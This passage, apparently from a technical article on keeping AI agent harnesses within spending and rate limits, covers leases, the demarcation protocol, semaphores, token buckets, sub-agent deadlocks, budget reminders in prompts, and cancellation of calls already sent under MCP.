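Recovering the share of a machine that stops responding is harder. Suppose a central service controls a $10 budget and gives machine A $2. A spends $1.50 and then loses its connection. If the service reassigns the whole $2 to another machine, the group can spend $11.50 in total. If it waits for A indefinitely, no other machine can use the unspent $0.50.

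A lease is a share with an expiry time. If A's lease lasts ten minutes, A can't start any calls under it after that. The service has no record yet of how much A spent, so it has to treat the full $2 as spent until it gets a report from A or a bill from the provider. But once the lease has expired and A's last calls have finished, A's spending can't grow. If the final bill is $1.50, the service can safely give the remaining $0.50 to another sub-agent.

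This requires the machines' clocks to match. If A's clock is 30 seconds behind the service's, A can keep starting calls for 30 seconds after the lease expires on the service's clock. The service therefore has to wait a little past the stated expiry, and longer still for calls in progress to finish.

Khan outlines a service in which each machine obtains a lease, spends from it locally and reports the actual cost. Rust's rules would prevent a program from copying its lease. Khan considers the main difficulty to be network failures during the final cost report. The full implementation and evaluation are left to future work.

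Khan takes the idea of a lease from Gray and Cheriton's 1989 work on keeping cached files consistent. Mazumdar and Chrysanthis associate leases with rules that require copies of data to be equal, and the demarcation protocol with rules that set inequalities. A budget is a rule of the second kind, since combined spending has to stay at or below the cap.

### Lost messages and the demarcation protocol

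*The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) describes how databases on separate machines can obey a common limit without checking with each other on every change. In one example, two air bases must keep at least 100 planes between them. Each base has 80 planes and a local minimum of 50, so each can send out 30 without consulting the other.

They also apply the method to a project's budget, which headquarters stores on one machine while the project records its expenses on another. The budget starts at 20 and expenses start at zero, and each machine has a limit of 10. The project can spend up to 10 without asking headquarters, and headquarters can cut the budget to 10 without asking the project. An operator could use the same arrangement to lower an agent's budget during a run.

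To change the limits, one machine first makes the change that can't break the common rule, and only then does the other use the room this creates. For two machines that share $10, lowering a limit is safe and raising one is not. Machine 1 can transfer $2 to machine 2 as follows:

| Step | Machine 1's limit | Machine 2's limit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $5 | $5 | $10 |
| Machine 1 lowers its limit and sends a message | $3 | $5 | $8 |
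| Machine 2 receives the message and raises its limit | $3 | $7 | $10 |

If the message never arrives, the limits stay at $3 and $5. Neither machine can spend the missing $2, but they still can't exceed the cap. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina prove that the limits satisfy the common rule at all times, however late the messages arrive. The order of arrival doesn't matter either, because each message contains the amount of the change rather than the new limit. Additions of $2 and $1 raise a limit by $3 in either order.

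A machine can recover stranded money by resending the message, but if the first message was only late, machine 2 could add $2 twice, and the limits would be $3 and $9. In the proof, each transfer counts once, so a harness that resends messages has to number them and ignore duplicates.

A crash can cause a similar error. If machine 1 restarts with its old limit of $5 after machine 2 has raised its own to $7, the two can spend $12. Machine 1 therefore has to save its lower limit to permanent storage before sending the message. It also can't lower the limit below what it has already spent, and an agent harness would have to count open reservations as spent.

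A machine that needs more money asks the other to lower its limit. The other machine can refuse or give up less than requested. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina suggest asking before the money runs out, and their example policy divides the unspent amount equally. If each machine has a limit of $5 and they have spent $1.00 and $4.80, $4.20 remains. Giving each machine $2.10 of that produces new limits of $3.10 and $6.90. When no money remains, a machine should wait before asking again, since repeated requests only add traffic.

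Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina calculated that their method could process 25% to 83% more transactions than two-phase commit, a standard method in which machines agree on each change. The figures come from a model with assumed processing times in which no transaction reaches its local limit. An agent whose calls take several seconds would gain little from faster bookkeeping. It would gain more during a network failure, when each machine could keep working within its own limit but could not borrow from the others.

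## Limiting how many calls run at once and how fast they start

Reservations and separate shares both depend on knowing what a call could cost, but a harness can also limit calls without knowing their prices. A concurrency cap restricts how many calls can run at once, and a rate limit restricts how many can start in a given period. Developers mainly use these limits to avoid overloading a machine or exceeding a provider's quota, but the limits also affect how far spending can exceed a spending cap.

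### In progress, per minute and in total

A concurrency cap of one still lets an agent start 60 one-second calls a minute, or 86,400 a day, if it makes them one after another.

In July 2026, Anthropic capped the number of ordinary sub-agents that Claude Code can run at once, at 20 by default, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026). In August it removed a separate cap of 200 such sub-agents per session so that long sessions could keep starting new ones, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026). If each sub-agent runs for two minutes, the limit of 20 at once allows about 10 new ones a minute. At that rate, a session would have reached the old cap in 20 minutes, but it can now keep starting sub-agents for as long as it runs.

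By default, OpenClaw limits a swarm, its term for a group of sub-agents, to 32 sub-agents running at once and 200 in total, according to its *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*.

### How a semaphore works

A program often enforces a concurrency cap with a semaphore, which is a counter of free slots. With a cap of three, it works as follows:

1. The counter starts at 3.
2. Before each call, the harness checks the counter. If it is above zero, the harness lowers it by one and sends the call. The check and the change have to be atomic, or two calls could take the last slot.
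3. If the counter is at zero, the call waits in a queue or the harness refuses it.
4. When a call ends, the harness raises the counter by one and wakes the next call in the queue.

If a semaphore allows three calls at once and five four-second searches arrive together, three start immediately and the other two start after four seconds. All five still run, so a semaphore with a queue delays calls without reducing their number.

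Pydantic's *Concurrency* describes a limiter in Pydantic AI that caps how many requests to a model can run at once. Developers can share one limiter between several models or agents, so two models sharing a cap of 10 can have at most 10 requests in progress between them. Each request counts toward the cap until the model has finished answering, even if the answer arrives piece by piece. By default, any number of requests can wait, but developers can also cap the queue, in which case the framework raises an error for each request that doesn't fit. The limiter doesn't count tool calls, and it doesn't limit how often requests start or how many requests an agent makes in total.

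The harness has to free the slot however the call ends. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes synthetic-data software that frees slots after success, failure, timeout or cancellation. Dagster, a program for running data workflows, doesn't free some of its slots by default when a run fails or is cancelled. If the cap is one, a slot that isn't freed blocks every later run that needs it, according to Dagster's *Troubleshooting concurrency issues*.

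### How a token bucket works

A token bucket limits the average rate of calls but allows short bursts. The "tokens" are permits to start a call and have nothing to do with the word fragments that models process. A bucket of size b, refilled at r permits per second, works as follows:

1. The bucket starts full, with b permits.
2. Each call removes one permit when it starts.
3. If less than one whole permit is left, the call waits or the harness refuses it.
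4. New permits arrive at r per second until the bucket is full again. Any beyond that are lost.

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, gives an example with a bucket of four permits that gains a third of a permit per millisecond. Packets arrive once per millisecond, and each needs one permit. The bucket holds 4, 3⅓, 2⅔, 2, 1⅓ and ⅔ permits as the first six packets arrive, so the first five can go but the sixth has to wait.

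Over t seconds, the calls can use at most the b permits in a full bucket and the r × t permits that arrive, so

calls started ≤ b + r × t.

With b = 10 and r = 5, the bucket allows 310 calls in a minute, 18,010 in an hour and 432,010 in a day. It therefore caps the total only if something also caps the running time. If the harness stops the run after 10 minutes, the agent can start at most 3,010 calls.

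Some harnesses count recent calls instead. ai-tool-guard, a package for limiting tool use, records when each call starts and allows a new one only if fewer than, say, 60 started in the past minute. A simpler counter that resets every minute would allow 60 calls just before the reset and 60 more just after it. ai-tool-guard's *Rate Limiting* gives this burst as the reason for its method. The package separately checks how many calls are in progress.

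### From a rate to a number in progress

Little's law, a theorem about queues, connects the two kinds of limit:

average number in progress = calls started per second × average duration in seconds.

If 5 calls start each second and each lasts 8 seconds, 40 are in progress on average. The calls that start each second need 40 seconds of running time in total, so 40 must overlap to get through that much in one second. Little's law, which gives this average, applies over a long enough period in which calls finish as fast as they start. More than 40 can be in progress during a burst.

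A rate limit alone doesn't limit how many calls are in progress. If an agent starts 5 searches a second and the search service slows from 8 seconds per search to 30, the number in progress rises from 40 to 150. Under a concurrency cap alone, the start rate still depends on how long calls take. With 10 slots, an agent can start 1.25 calls a second if each takes 8 seconds, but 10 a second if each takes one second.

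Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HiveMind*, tested what happens when agents exceed a provider's rate limit. They had previously run 11 Claude Code agents on one account, and three failed with connection errors after using a combined total of about 135,000 tokens. HiveMind is a proxy program that relays the agents' requests, using a concurrency cap, a rate limit and automatic retries. Its default settings for Anthropic allow 5 requests at once and 50 a minute. If each request took 3 seconds, running 5 at once would allow 100 a minute, so the concurrency cap alone would not keep the agents within the rate limit.

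In a test with 11 simulated agents, 9 failed when HiveMind used only its concurrency cap, 7 failed when it used everything except retries, and none failed with the full system. The test favors retries because the simulated server returned random errors for about 13% of requests and each agent stopped at the first error that reached it. In another run of the same scenario, two of the 11 agents failed with the full system, so differences of one or two agents mean little.

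HiveMind and *NeMo Data Designer* lower the cap on concurrent calls when the provider rejects a request for exceeding its rate limit, then raise it gradually as conditions improve. Calls already in progress continue, so the number running can stay above a lowered cap for a while.

### Less overshoot in exchange for more time

When a harness records each call's cost only after the call finishes, the most the agents can overspend grows with the number of calls in progress, so a concurrency cap reduces it. Suppose agents have to make 40 searches that each take 8 seconds and cost $0.30, and the harness checks before each search that its price fits within the remaining budget. The table below shows how long the searches take if the budget covers all 40, and the last column shows the most the agents can overspend if it doesn't.

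| Searches allowed at once | Time for 40 searches | Largest possible overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 s | $11.70 |
| 10 | 32 s | $2.70 |
| 4 | 80 s | $0.90 |
| 1 | 320 s | $0 |

Only a cap of one, which makes the calls run sequentially, removes the overshoot completely, and here it takes 40 times as long as running everything at once. Reservations also remove it, without making the calls wait for each other as long as the budget has room for them. Sequential execution is easier to justify for a few dangerous actions. In one of ai-tool-guard's examples, an agent can delete only one record at a time and at most three per minute, while its other tools can run in parallel.

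The table assumes that each search keeps its slot until the harness has recorded its cost. If the harness frees the slot when the result arrives but adds the cost to the total later, the overshoot can be larger. With Google's 10-minute delay, even searches made one at a time could leave $90 missing from the total. A rate limit helps more here than a limit on simultaneous calls. With a bucket that holds one permit and gains one per minute, at most 11 searches, costing $3.30, could be missing.

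### Which calls share a limit

The harness needs a rule for which calls count toward the same limit. Programmers call the value it uses to group them a key. Suppose two users share a company account, each runs three agents, and all the agents use the same four tools. A limit of five calls at once allows very different totals depending on the key:

| Key | Separate limits | Most calls at once |
|---|---|---|
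| Agent | 6 | 30 |
| Tool | 4 | 20 |
| User | 2 | 10 |
| Account | 1 | 5 |

When an agent starts others and each has its own limits, the combined limits on concurrent calls and call rates grow with the number of agents. For example, N token buckets of size b and rate r together allow bursts of N × b calls and an average of N × r calls per second. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, each session can have five active sub-agents by default, and sub-agents can start others down to depth five. These two limits alone allow 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents at once. The limit of five active sub-agents is tighter than OpenClaw's limit of eight running ones, so a session can reach 30 sub-agents over two levels by default, and 72 only if the developer raises the limit of five.

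A limit per user covers all of that user's agents. Arcjet's *How to Enforce Token and Spend Budgets on AI Agents* recommends this as the default for products with customers. It advises checking the limit at each tool call, because a check on the user's incoming request would count one request even if it led to 50 tool calls. Arcjet, which sells such a limiter, also warns against letting the caller change the key, the identifier under which calls are counted. If the model supplies the key as an argument, it can get a fresh allowance by supplying a different one. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for agents' access to tools, has a milder version of this problem. Its example limit applies to each combination of credential and internet address, so one credential used from three addresses gets three allowances.

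Anthropic and OpenAI set rate limits for a whole organization, and *Beyond Training* (2026) lists several that apply at once, including requests and tokens per minute. An account-wide limit doesn't grow with the number of agents, but one busy agent can use all of it. Giving each agent a separate share prevents this, but part of a share can go unused, as with a divided budget.

### A proxy for several workloads

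In the Stanford University student project *DAG-Aware Request Scheduling for LLM Agent Workloads Under External Rate Limits*, Yalcinkaya, Henriksson and De tried to use a shared account's limit more efficiently. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram of which tasks depend on which.) Their proxy relays requests from many agent workloads to OpenAI, using one token bucket for requests per minute and another for model tokens per minute. It reserves an estimated number of tokens for each request and corrects the reservation when OpenAI reports the actual usage.

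The proxy also tracks how many unfinished requests each workload has, whether running or waiting, and gives priority to the workload with the fewest. An agent that requests five analyses in parallel usually can't continue until it has all five. Once four have finished, the last one moves ahead of requests from workloads that still have several unfinished.

The students tested 30 workloads of 11 requests each on GPT-4.1 nano. Each workload made a plan, ran five analyses in parallel, wrote a draft, ran three reviews in parallel and wrote a final version. The limits were artificial, and workloads arrived either steadily or in bursts. One baseline was a queue that served requests in order of arrival. In the other, each workload retried rejected requests on its own, waiting longer after each rejection. The table gives the average time per workload in seconds, with the time by which 95% had finished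 in parentheses.

| Method | 20 requests a minute, steady | 20 requests a minute, bursts | 40,000 tokens a minute, steady | 40,000 tokens a minute, bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate retries | 745 (877) | 601 (888) | 897 (1,097) | 870 (1,125) |
| Order of arrival | 729 (831) | 648 (800) | 826 (1,114) | 720 (954) |
| Fewest unfinished first | 479 (828) | 421 (710) | 647 (1,085) | 594 (1,000) |
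| Fewest unfinished first, skipping requests that don't fit | 481 (812) | 426 (702) | 932 (1,160) | 864 (1,092) |

Giving priority to workloads with the fewest unfinished requests reduced the average time by 18% to 35% compared with handling requests in order of arrival. The slowest workloads gained much less, and in one scenario they took longer. At 20 requests a minute, all 330 requests take about a quarter of an hour in any order, so the proxy can only help some workloads finish sooner.

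In one scenario, Yalcinkaya and colleagues' proxy made the average time 44% longer by skipping requests that didn't fit the remaining token allowance. Their token estimates were about 31% too high, so the proxy often held back large requests that other work depended on.

They also ran 200 workloads under OpenAI's real limits of 5,000 requests and two million tokens a minute. The average time was 15% lower than with order of arrival when workloads arrived in bursts and 9% lower when 10 arrived per second, but 5% higher when four arrived per second and the queue was short. Each comparison seems to rest on a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

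### Parents that hold the slots their children need

A concurrency cap can deadlock a group of agents. Suppose a harness allows four agents at once, and each agent keeps its slot until it finishes its task. Four parent agents take all the slots, then each requests a sub-agent and waits for the result. The sub-agents can't start until a parent frees a slot, but no parent can free its slot until its sub-agent finishes. The deadlock lasts indefinitely unless a timeout or a person ends it.

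With three parents, the fourth slot stays free for the sub-agents to use one at a time. But if a sub-agent in that slot starts its own sub-agent and waits for it, the group is stuck again. A harness can therefore work in a small test but get stuck when more agents run or when they delegate more deeply.

The deadlock can happen only if parents hold a slot while they wait. According to LangChain's *running subagents in the background*, a parent that calls a sub-agent as an ordinary tool can't do anything else until the sub-agent answers. Whether it holds a slot during that time depends on what the limiter covers. Pydantic AI's model limiter covers only the model's response, which ends before the tool runs, so a waiting parent holds no slot. If a limiter covered each agent's whole run, a waiting parent would keep its slot and the deadlock could occur.

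OpenClaw lets a parent start its sub-agents, end its turn and continue when the results arrive. Its separate slots for each session also prevent the deadlock, but they let the number of sub-agents multiply at every level. A harness that needs one cap for the whole group can instead refuse to start a sub-agent when no slot is free. The parent then gets an error and can do the work itself.

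## Telling the agent how much of its budget remains

A harness can refuse a call, delay it or reserve money for it only after the model has requested it. It can also tell the model how much of the budget remains, so that the model requests fewer calls or chooses them better. A limit that appears only in the prompt is an instruction, and the model may not follow it. If the prompt says "use at most 20 searches" but the harness doesn't enforce that limit, a 21st search will still run if the model requests it.

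### How the balance reaches the model

The harness writes the remaining budget into the text it sends to the model, usually right after a tool result. *pydantic-ai-tool-budget*, an add-on for Pydantic AI, inserts lines such as "search: 3/5 calls used, 2 remaining". It puts them in the conversation rather than in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of each request. Providers often charge less for input that repeats the beginning of an earlier request, and a changing number near the start would lose that discount. Developers can hide the reminder until only a few calls are left.

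Suppose an agent has five searches left and a user asks it to compare eight hotels. Without the balance in its context, the model may request eight searches in one batch, and the harness then has to either run only the first five or refuse all eight. If the harness includes the balance, the model can request searches for only the five most promising hotels, and the harness can run them all in parallel, ending exactly at the cap. This works because nothing else uses the allowance after the harness writes the balance and before it starts the batch.

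### When the balance is out of date

Suppose three sub-agents share the five searches and the harness prompts them at the same time. Each prompt lists five searches remaining, so each model plans a batch of five. Together they request 15, although every model has followed its instructions. If the harness doesn't enforce the cap, the group exceeds it by 10. If the harness reserves each search before sending it, it runs five and refuses 10, which stays within the cap but leaves at least two of the three plans incomplete.

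Giving each sub-agent its own share of the budget avoids this problem. If three sub-agents get two, two and one searches, none of them can change the number in another's prompt.

Calls in progress also make it harder to choose which balance to give the model. Suppose the cap is $10, with $6 in recorded spending and $3 reserved for calls in progress. A balance of $4 is too high if those calls cost the full $3, but $1 may be too low because settling the calls may release some of the reserved money. The harness can report both the $1 available now and the up to $3 that may be released later.

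Even a single agent can get a misleading balance from its own batch. Suppose it has five searches left and requests three, and the harness adds a reminder of the remaining balance as each one finishes. The reminders say 4, 3 and 2 in order of completion. If the first search finishes last and the harness returns the results in the order requested, the model reads 2, 4 and 3, so the last balance it sees is 3 when only two searches remain. The harness can avoid this by reporting the balance once, after the whole batch finishes.

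### Work that a warned agent can finish

The main argument for showing an agent its remaining budget is that it can then finish something useful before the harness cuts it off. The documentation for *pydantic-ai-tool-budget* calls Pydantic AI's own limit on tool calls a "silent kill switch", because the run ends in an error and the user may never receive the work already done.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested this idea with a prompt add-on named Budget Tracker. Their search agent has one allowance for search queries and another for web pages. After each tool result, the harness adds the amounts used and remaining. The prompt also advises the model how much to request at each level:

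| Budget left | Search queries | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5 in one batch | up to 2 or 3 |
| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 10% to 30% | 1 | at most 1 |
| Under 10% | 1 query or page in total, only if essential | |

A single call can contain several queries, and each query uses one unit. The agent reads each call's results and the new balance before it makes another call.

The largest gain was in programming. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, with a limit on tool calls per task.

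| Limit | Solved without the balance | Solved with the balance | Average calls without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 calls | 36.8% | 55.4% | 46.0 / 45.7 |
| 70 calls | 63.0% | 70.0% | 53.6 / 55.1 |

At the lower limit of 50 calls, the agent used 46 on average when it wasn't told how many remained, so many runs probably reached the limit before the agent had finished a fix. When it was told, it made about as many calls but solved 50% more tasks. The advantage was smaller at 70 calls, as we would expect if knowing the balance mainly helps the agent finish in time.

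Showing agents their balance produced only small gains on web research. With 100 units for each tool, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 14.6%, and two other models gained one to two points. Some of the gains on the three search tests were no larger than the variation between runs. Few of these runs came near the limit. Without the balance, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches whether it was allowed 30 or 100.

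Showing the agent its balance doesn't necessarily save money either. Liu, Wang and colleagues emphasize that Gemini 2.5 Pro with Budget Tracker and a limit of 10 matched the accuracy of the plain agent with a limit of 100, at 31% lower cost. But compared with the plain agent at the same limit of 10, Budget Tracker raised the cost per question from 5.2 to 6.8 cents and accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%.

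Their larger system, BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling), checks each proposed answer against every condition in the question. It then accepts the answer, continues the same line of research or switches to another, depending partly on how much budget is left. BATS keeps making new attempts until one of the allowances runs out, and a model then picks the best answer.

BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp with Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost double the plain agent's score under the same limits, but it made about 87 searches and cost $1.10 per question, while the plain agent made 14 and cost $0.10. It is fairer to compare BATS with a majority vote over repeated runs of the plain agent. On a Chinese web research test, a version of BATS that stopped at its first verified answer scored over 37% for about $0.23 per question, while the majority vote cost more than $0.50 for a similar score.

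The paper calls these repeated runs "parallel scaling", but each run has its own fixed budget, so one run can't make the balance shown to another out of date. The gains therefore apply to agents with their own budgets and are not evidence that showing the balance helps when several agents draw on one budget at once.

### Spending past a visible limit

A model may also ignore the balance or misjudge what its plan will cost. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models often underestimate how much they use. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overspend when the limit is stated only in the prompt. In each of 765 tasks, the agent had a budget of 50 units and called tools one at a time, choosing from 20 with random prices of 5 to 50 units per call.

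| Control | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-5 nano: within budget | GPT-5 nano: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 34.5% | 19.1% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 67.2% | 30.9% | 87.6% | 48.5% |
| BATS with an enforced budget | 100% | 53.0% | 100% | 52.8% |
| INTENT | 100% | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% |

Cost information in the prompt made a large difference, but GPT-4.1 mini still overspent on about a third of the tasks and GPT-5 nano on about an eighth, often by retrying failed calls. Both are small models, and stronger ones may keep to a stated budget more reliably.

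INTENT, the method that the paper proposes, checks whether the agent can afford the rest of its plan before it runs the next call:

1. A model trained to imitate tools supplies made-up results, each of which gives the agent what it wanted. The agent continues from these results until it reaches an answer, which reveals the calls it plans to make.
2. For each planned call k, with price cₖ, the software estimates the probability ρₖ that the real call will succeed. An agent that retries until it succeeds needs 1/ρₖ attempts on average, so the expected cost is cₖ/ρₖ.
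3. The harness runs the next call only if its own price fits the remaining budget B and γ × Σ cₖ/ρₖ ≤ B, where γ is a setting for how cautious to be.
4. If the plan is too expensive, the harness returns the planned calls and their probabilities so that the agent can try another plan.

Suppose 50 units remain and the plan has two calls. The first costs 10 and succeeds half the time, for an expected cost of 20. The second costs 24 and succeeds 80% of the time, for an expected cost of 30. At γ = 1, the estimate for the plan is 50 and the harness allows it. At γ = 1.2, the estimate rises to 60 and the harness rejects it.

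Checking the next call's price is enough to keep a sequential agent within budget. The forecast helps the agent spend its money better by steering it away from plans it can't afford to complete. Neither the price check nor the forecast reserves money, so parallel agents could pass both and still overspend together. The perfect record in the table therefore applies only to sequential calls.

INTENT used 1.7 times as many tokens as the plain agent with GPT-4.1 mini and 2.4 times as many with GPT-5 nano. The budget covers only the tools, so it doesn't count tokens. The tool prices were invented, and a language model judged which tasks the agents had solved.

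### Six problems with one budget

An agent can stay within its budget and still use it badly. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models divide a budget among the six problems in a contest. It has 50 contests each in mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. In one setting, the model has no tools and a limit on output tokens across all six problems. In the other, an agent works on a command line with a limit on actions across all six, and the harness shows it how many it has used and how many remain.

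An action is a command that computes something, such as one that runs Python, compiles or tests a program, or searches a text. Each action uses exactly one unit of the budget, even if it fails or performs many computations. Reading files, writing answers and recording which problem the agent is working on don't count against it. One response can contain several commands, and the harness counts each separately. Once the budget is used up, the harness blocks further computation but still lets the agent write down and submit the answers it has.

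Wang and colleagues set the budgets at 20% or 80% of the actions each model had used without a limit. Depending on the model and subject, this left 1 to 8 actions for all six problems under the tight budget and 6 to 32 under the loose one. They also ran each problem on its own, five times at each of five budget levels, and used the results to calculate which division of the contest budget would have solved the most problems. The resulting reference score depends on knowledge that no agent has during a contest, so an agent can't be expected to match it.

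The table gives the average number of problems solved out of six across the three subjects, with the reference score in parentheses.

| Model, with tools | Tight budget | Loose budget |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.81 (5.08) | 4.23 (5.36) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 4.01 (4.35) | 4.83 (5.31) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.43 (4.33) | 4.09 (5.07) |
| Hy-3 | 1.34 (3.17) | 1.25 (4.01) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.45 (3.96) | 4.64 (5.36) |
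| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.49 (3.97) | 4.83 (5.15) |

Each model is best compared with its own reference rather than with the other models, because their budgets differed and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran with extended reasoning turned off. Across both settings, both budgets and all three subjects, the six models fell short of the reference in 71 of 72 cases and matched it in one. Hy-3 solved slightly fewer problems with the loose budget than with the tight one.

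In one programming contest, DeepSeek-Chat, another of the models tested, began by noting that it had ten counted actions. It used all ten on Problem C without producing a correct solution and never tried the other five problems. When it worked on problems individually, it had solved four of those five in two actions each, so eight actions could have earned four points. Instead, it scored zero. It had the correct count of its remaining actions but did not consider whether another problem would be a better use of them.

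The harness can correct some of these choices by enforcing rules. Wang and colleagues tested three models under the tight budget with a rule that the agent must try every problem once before taking a second action on any of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score rose from 2.60 to 4.10, and the other two models also improved in programming. But Hy-3's abstract reasoning score fell from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rule helps in programming because compiling and testing show which problems deserve more work.

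R³-Bench tests one agent at a time and doesn't measure what happens when several agents spend from the same budget. Every tool-using agent in the main test has its remaining budget in its prompt, so the scores don't measure how much that information helps. They do show that a model can spend its budget badly even when the balance in its prompt is correct.

### Using both kinds of limit

A harness can both show the model its remaining balance and enforce the cap. The balance influences which calls the model requests, and the harness then decides which of them run. The proof that reservations keep spending under the cap holds for any sequence of requests, so a model that ignores the balance can waste the budget but can't exceed it. If the model requests too much because its balance is out of date, the harness refuses the call. Agent Contracts also pairs a budget stated in the prompt with a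 monitor.

A warning is useful only if the agent can still deliver its work when the budget runs out. R³-Bench doesn't count writing answers against the budget. *pydantic-ai-tool-budget* lets developers exempt a tool, such as one that saves the result, and replace an exhausted tool with an instruction for the model to summarize what it has. This scheme doesn't limit exempt tools, so they should be safe to use any number of times.

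If the cap is in money, the final answer uses part of the budget. A harness with a $10 cap could hold back $0.10 for that answer and tell the model it has $9.90 left. If three sub-agents each have to write a report before the main agent answers, the harness has to hold back enough for the three reports and the answer.

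## Stopping calls that have already been sent

A balance in the prompt and a check before each call both take effect before the harness sends a request. Sometimes a harness also has to deal with calls already in progress, because a user presses a stop button or because a harness that counts costs afterwards has just reached the cap. "Stopping" can then mean four different things:

- refusing new calls
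- no longer waiting for a call's result
- asking the service to cancel a call
- undoing the effect of a call that has finished

### Four bookings in progress at the cap

Suppose several sub-agents book hotel rooms at $100 each under a cap of $1,000, and the harness counts each booking when its confirmation arrives. One confirmation brings the recorded total to $1,000 while four more bookings have been sent but not counted. Booking A is waiting in its hotel's queue. Booking B is running. Booking C has finished, but its confirmation hasn't reached the harness. The connection for booking D broke, and the harness has no record of whether it went through.

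Refusing new calls does not affect these four bookings, which could bring the total to $1,400. The table shows what the other kinds of stop do.

| Booking | No longer waiting | Asking the service to cancel | Undoing the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, not started | The hotel still books the room | The hotel can drop the request | There is nothing to undo yet |
| B, running | The hotel still books the room | The hotel may be able to stop in time | The booking has to finish first |
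| C, finished but unreported | The harness may never record the $100 | Too late | The harness can give up the room, perhaps for a fee |
| D, lost connection | The hotel may still book the room | The message may not arrive, or may arrive too late | The harness first has to find out whether a booking exists |

Suppose the harness sends cancellations for all four bookings at once. After 0.1 seconds, C's confirmation arrives and the recorded total rises to $1,100. After 0.2 seconds, the cancellations reach the hotels. A's hotel drops the booking request, but B's has already charged the card and finishes the booking, which brings the total to $1,200. D's hotel never responds, so the real total is either $1,200 or $1,300.

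Cancellation can therefore reduce an overshoot, but it can't guarantee that spending stays within the cap. If the harness had reserved $100 for each booking before sending it, it would have refused these four, and the cap would have held even if every cancellation failed.

### Cancellation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI programs to outside tools and data. The harness is the client, and the tool runs on a server. Under the current rules in Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server that receives a cancellation should stop the work, free its resources and send no response. It may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognize the request, has already finished the work or can't cancel it.

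A cancellation can also arrive after the server has finished, or even after it has sent its response. The rules require both sides to handle this gracefully, but they don't require the server to undo anything. They advise the client to ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled. That makes sense for the model, which may have moved on to other work, but the harness needs to record the cost even when it doesn't pass the result to the model. Otherwise, its total would leave out bookings B and C, which cost $200.

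How a client cancels depends on the connection. If the server is a program on the same machine, the client sends a message with the request's ID. Over the web, it closes the stream that would have carried the response. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to treat any closed stream as a cancellation and advises it to stop work as soon as practical. The broken connection may therefore have cancelled booking D, unless the hotel had already finished. Closing a stream also prevents a late confirmation from arriving, so the harness could not have recorded C's $100 this way.

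Earlier versions of MCP let a client reconnect to a broken stream and collect the messages it had missed. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removes this feature. A broken stream now loses the request, and the client has to send it again under a new ID, which could produce a second booking. An optional extension, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, lets the server respond with a handle that the client can use to check on the call or request its cancellation. If the handle for booking D arrived before the connection broke, the harness could reconnect and find out what happened.

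None of this helps if the client never sends the cancellation. In the bug report *Cursor doesn't send MCP cancellation notifications when user clicks cancel button*, a user of the programming tool Cursor says the button sent nothing to the server, so the tool call kept running.

An MCP server normally sends no response to a cancelled request, so the harness has no confirmation that the work stopped. Under the Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard for connecting code editors to agents, a cancelled request can return either a valid partial result or an error that confirms the cancellation (*request cancellation stabilized*, 2026).

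### Stopping sub-agents together with their parent

Sub-agents that run as independent tasks can keep making calls after their parent has stopped. Structured concurrency is a way of writing programs that prevents this. A parent task starts its children inside a block of code, and the program can't leave that block until every child has ended, so no child can start another call after that. Cancelling the parent also cancels its children, and the program still waits for them to end before it continues.

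A Rust library for MCP servers, with source code on docs.rs, arranges tasks in nested regions. The server's region contains a region for each connection, which contains one for each request. Background tasks have a separate region and can keep running after the request that started them ends, until the server shuts down. To stop a background task sooner, a program has to cancel it using the task's ID.

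Structured concurrency covers only tasks inside the program. If a sub-agent is waiting for booking B when the harness cancels its parent, the sub-agent ends, but the hotel may still complete the booking. The harness therefore has to keep B's reservation against the limit open after the sub-agent ends.

### Timeouts and duplicate calls

A harness usually stops waiting for a call after a set time. MCP recommends a timeout for every request and advises the client to cancel the request when the time runs out. But the call may still be running, and if the harness sends a replacement, both can take effect.

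Suppose a hotel booking takes 90 seconds and the harness stops waiting after 30. At 35 seconds it checks the hotel's list of bookings, finds nothing and sends the request again. The second booking finishes at 45 seconds and the first at 90, so the user has two rooms. If the harness releases the $100 reserved for the first call and its concurrency slot at the timeout, its records also show only one $100 booking while two are running.

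Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents handle such failures in 25,930 simulated runs with nine models. The agents used services for tasks such as billing, email and publishing, and had instructions to perform every action exactly once. The six strongest models almost always checked before trying again. They repeated the action in 0.5% of runs when the request had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, and in 56% when the original request was still in progress.

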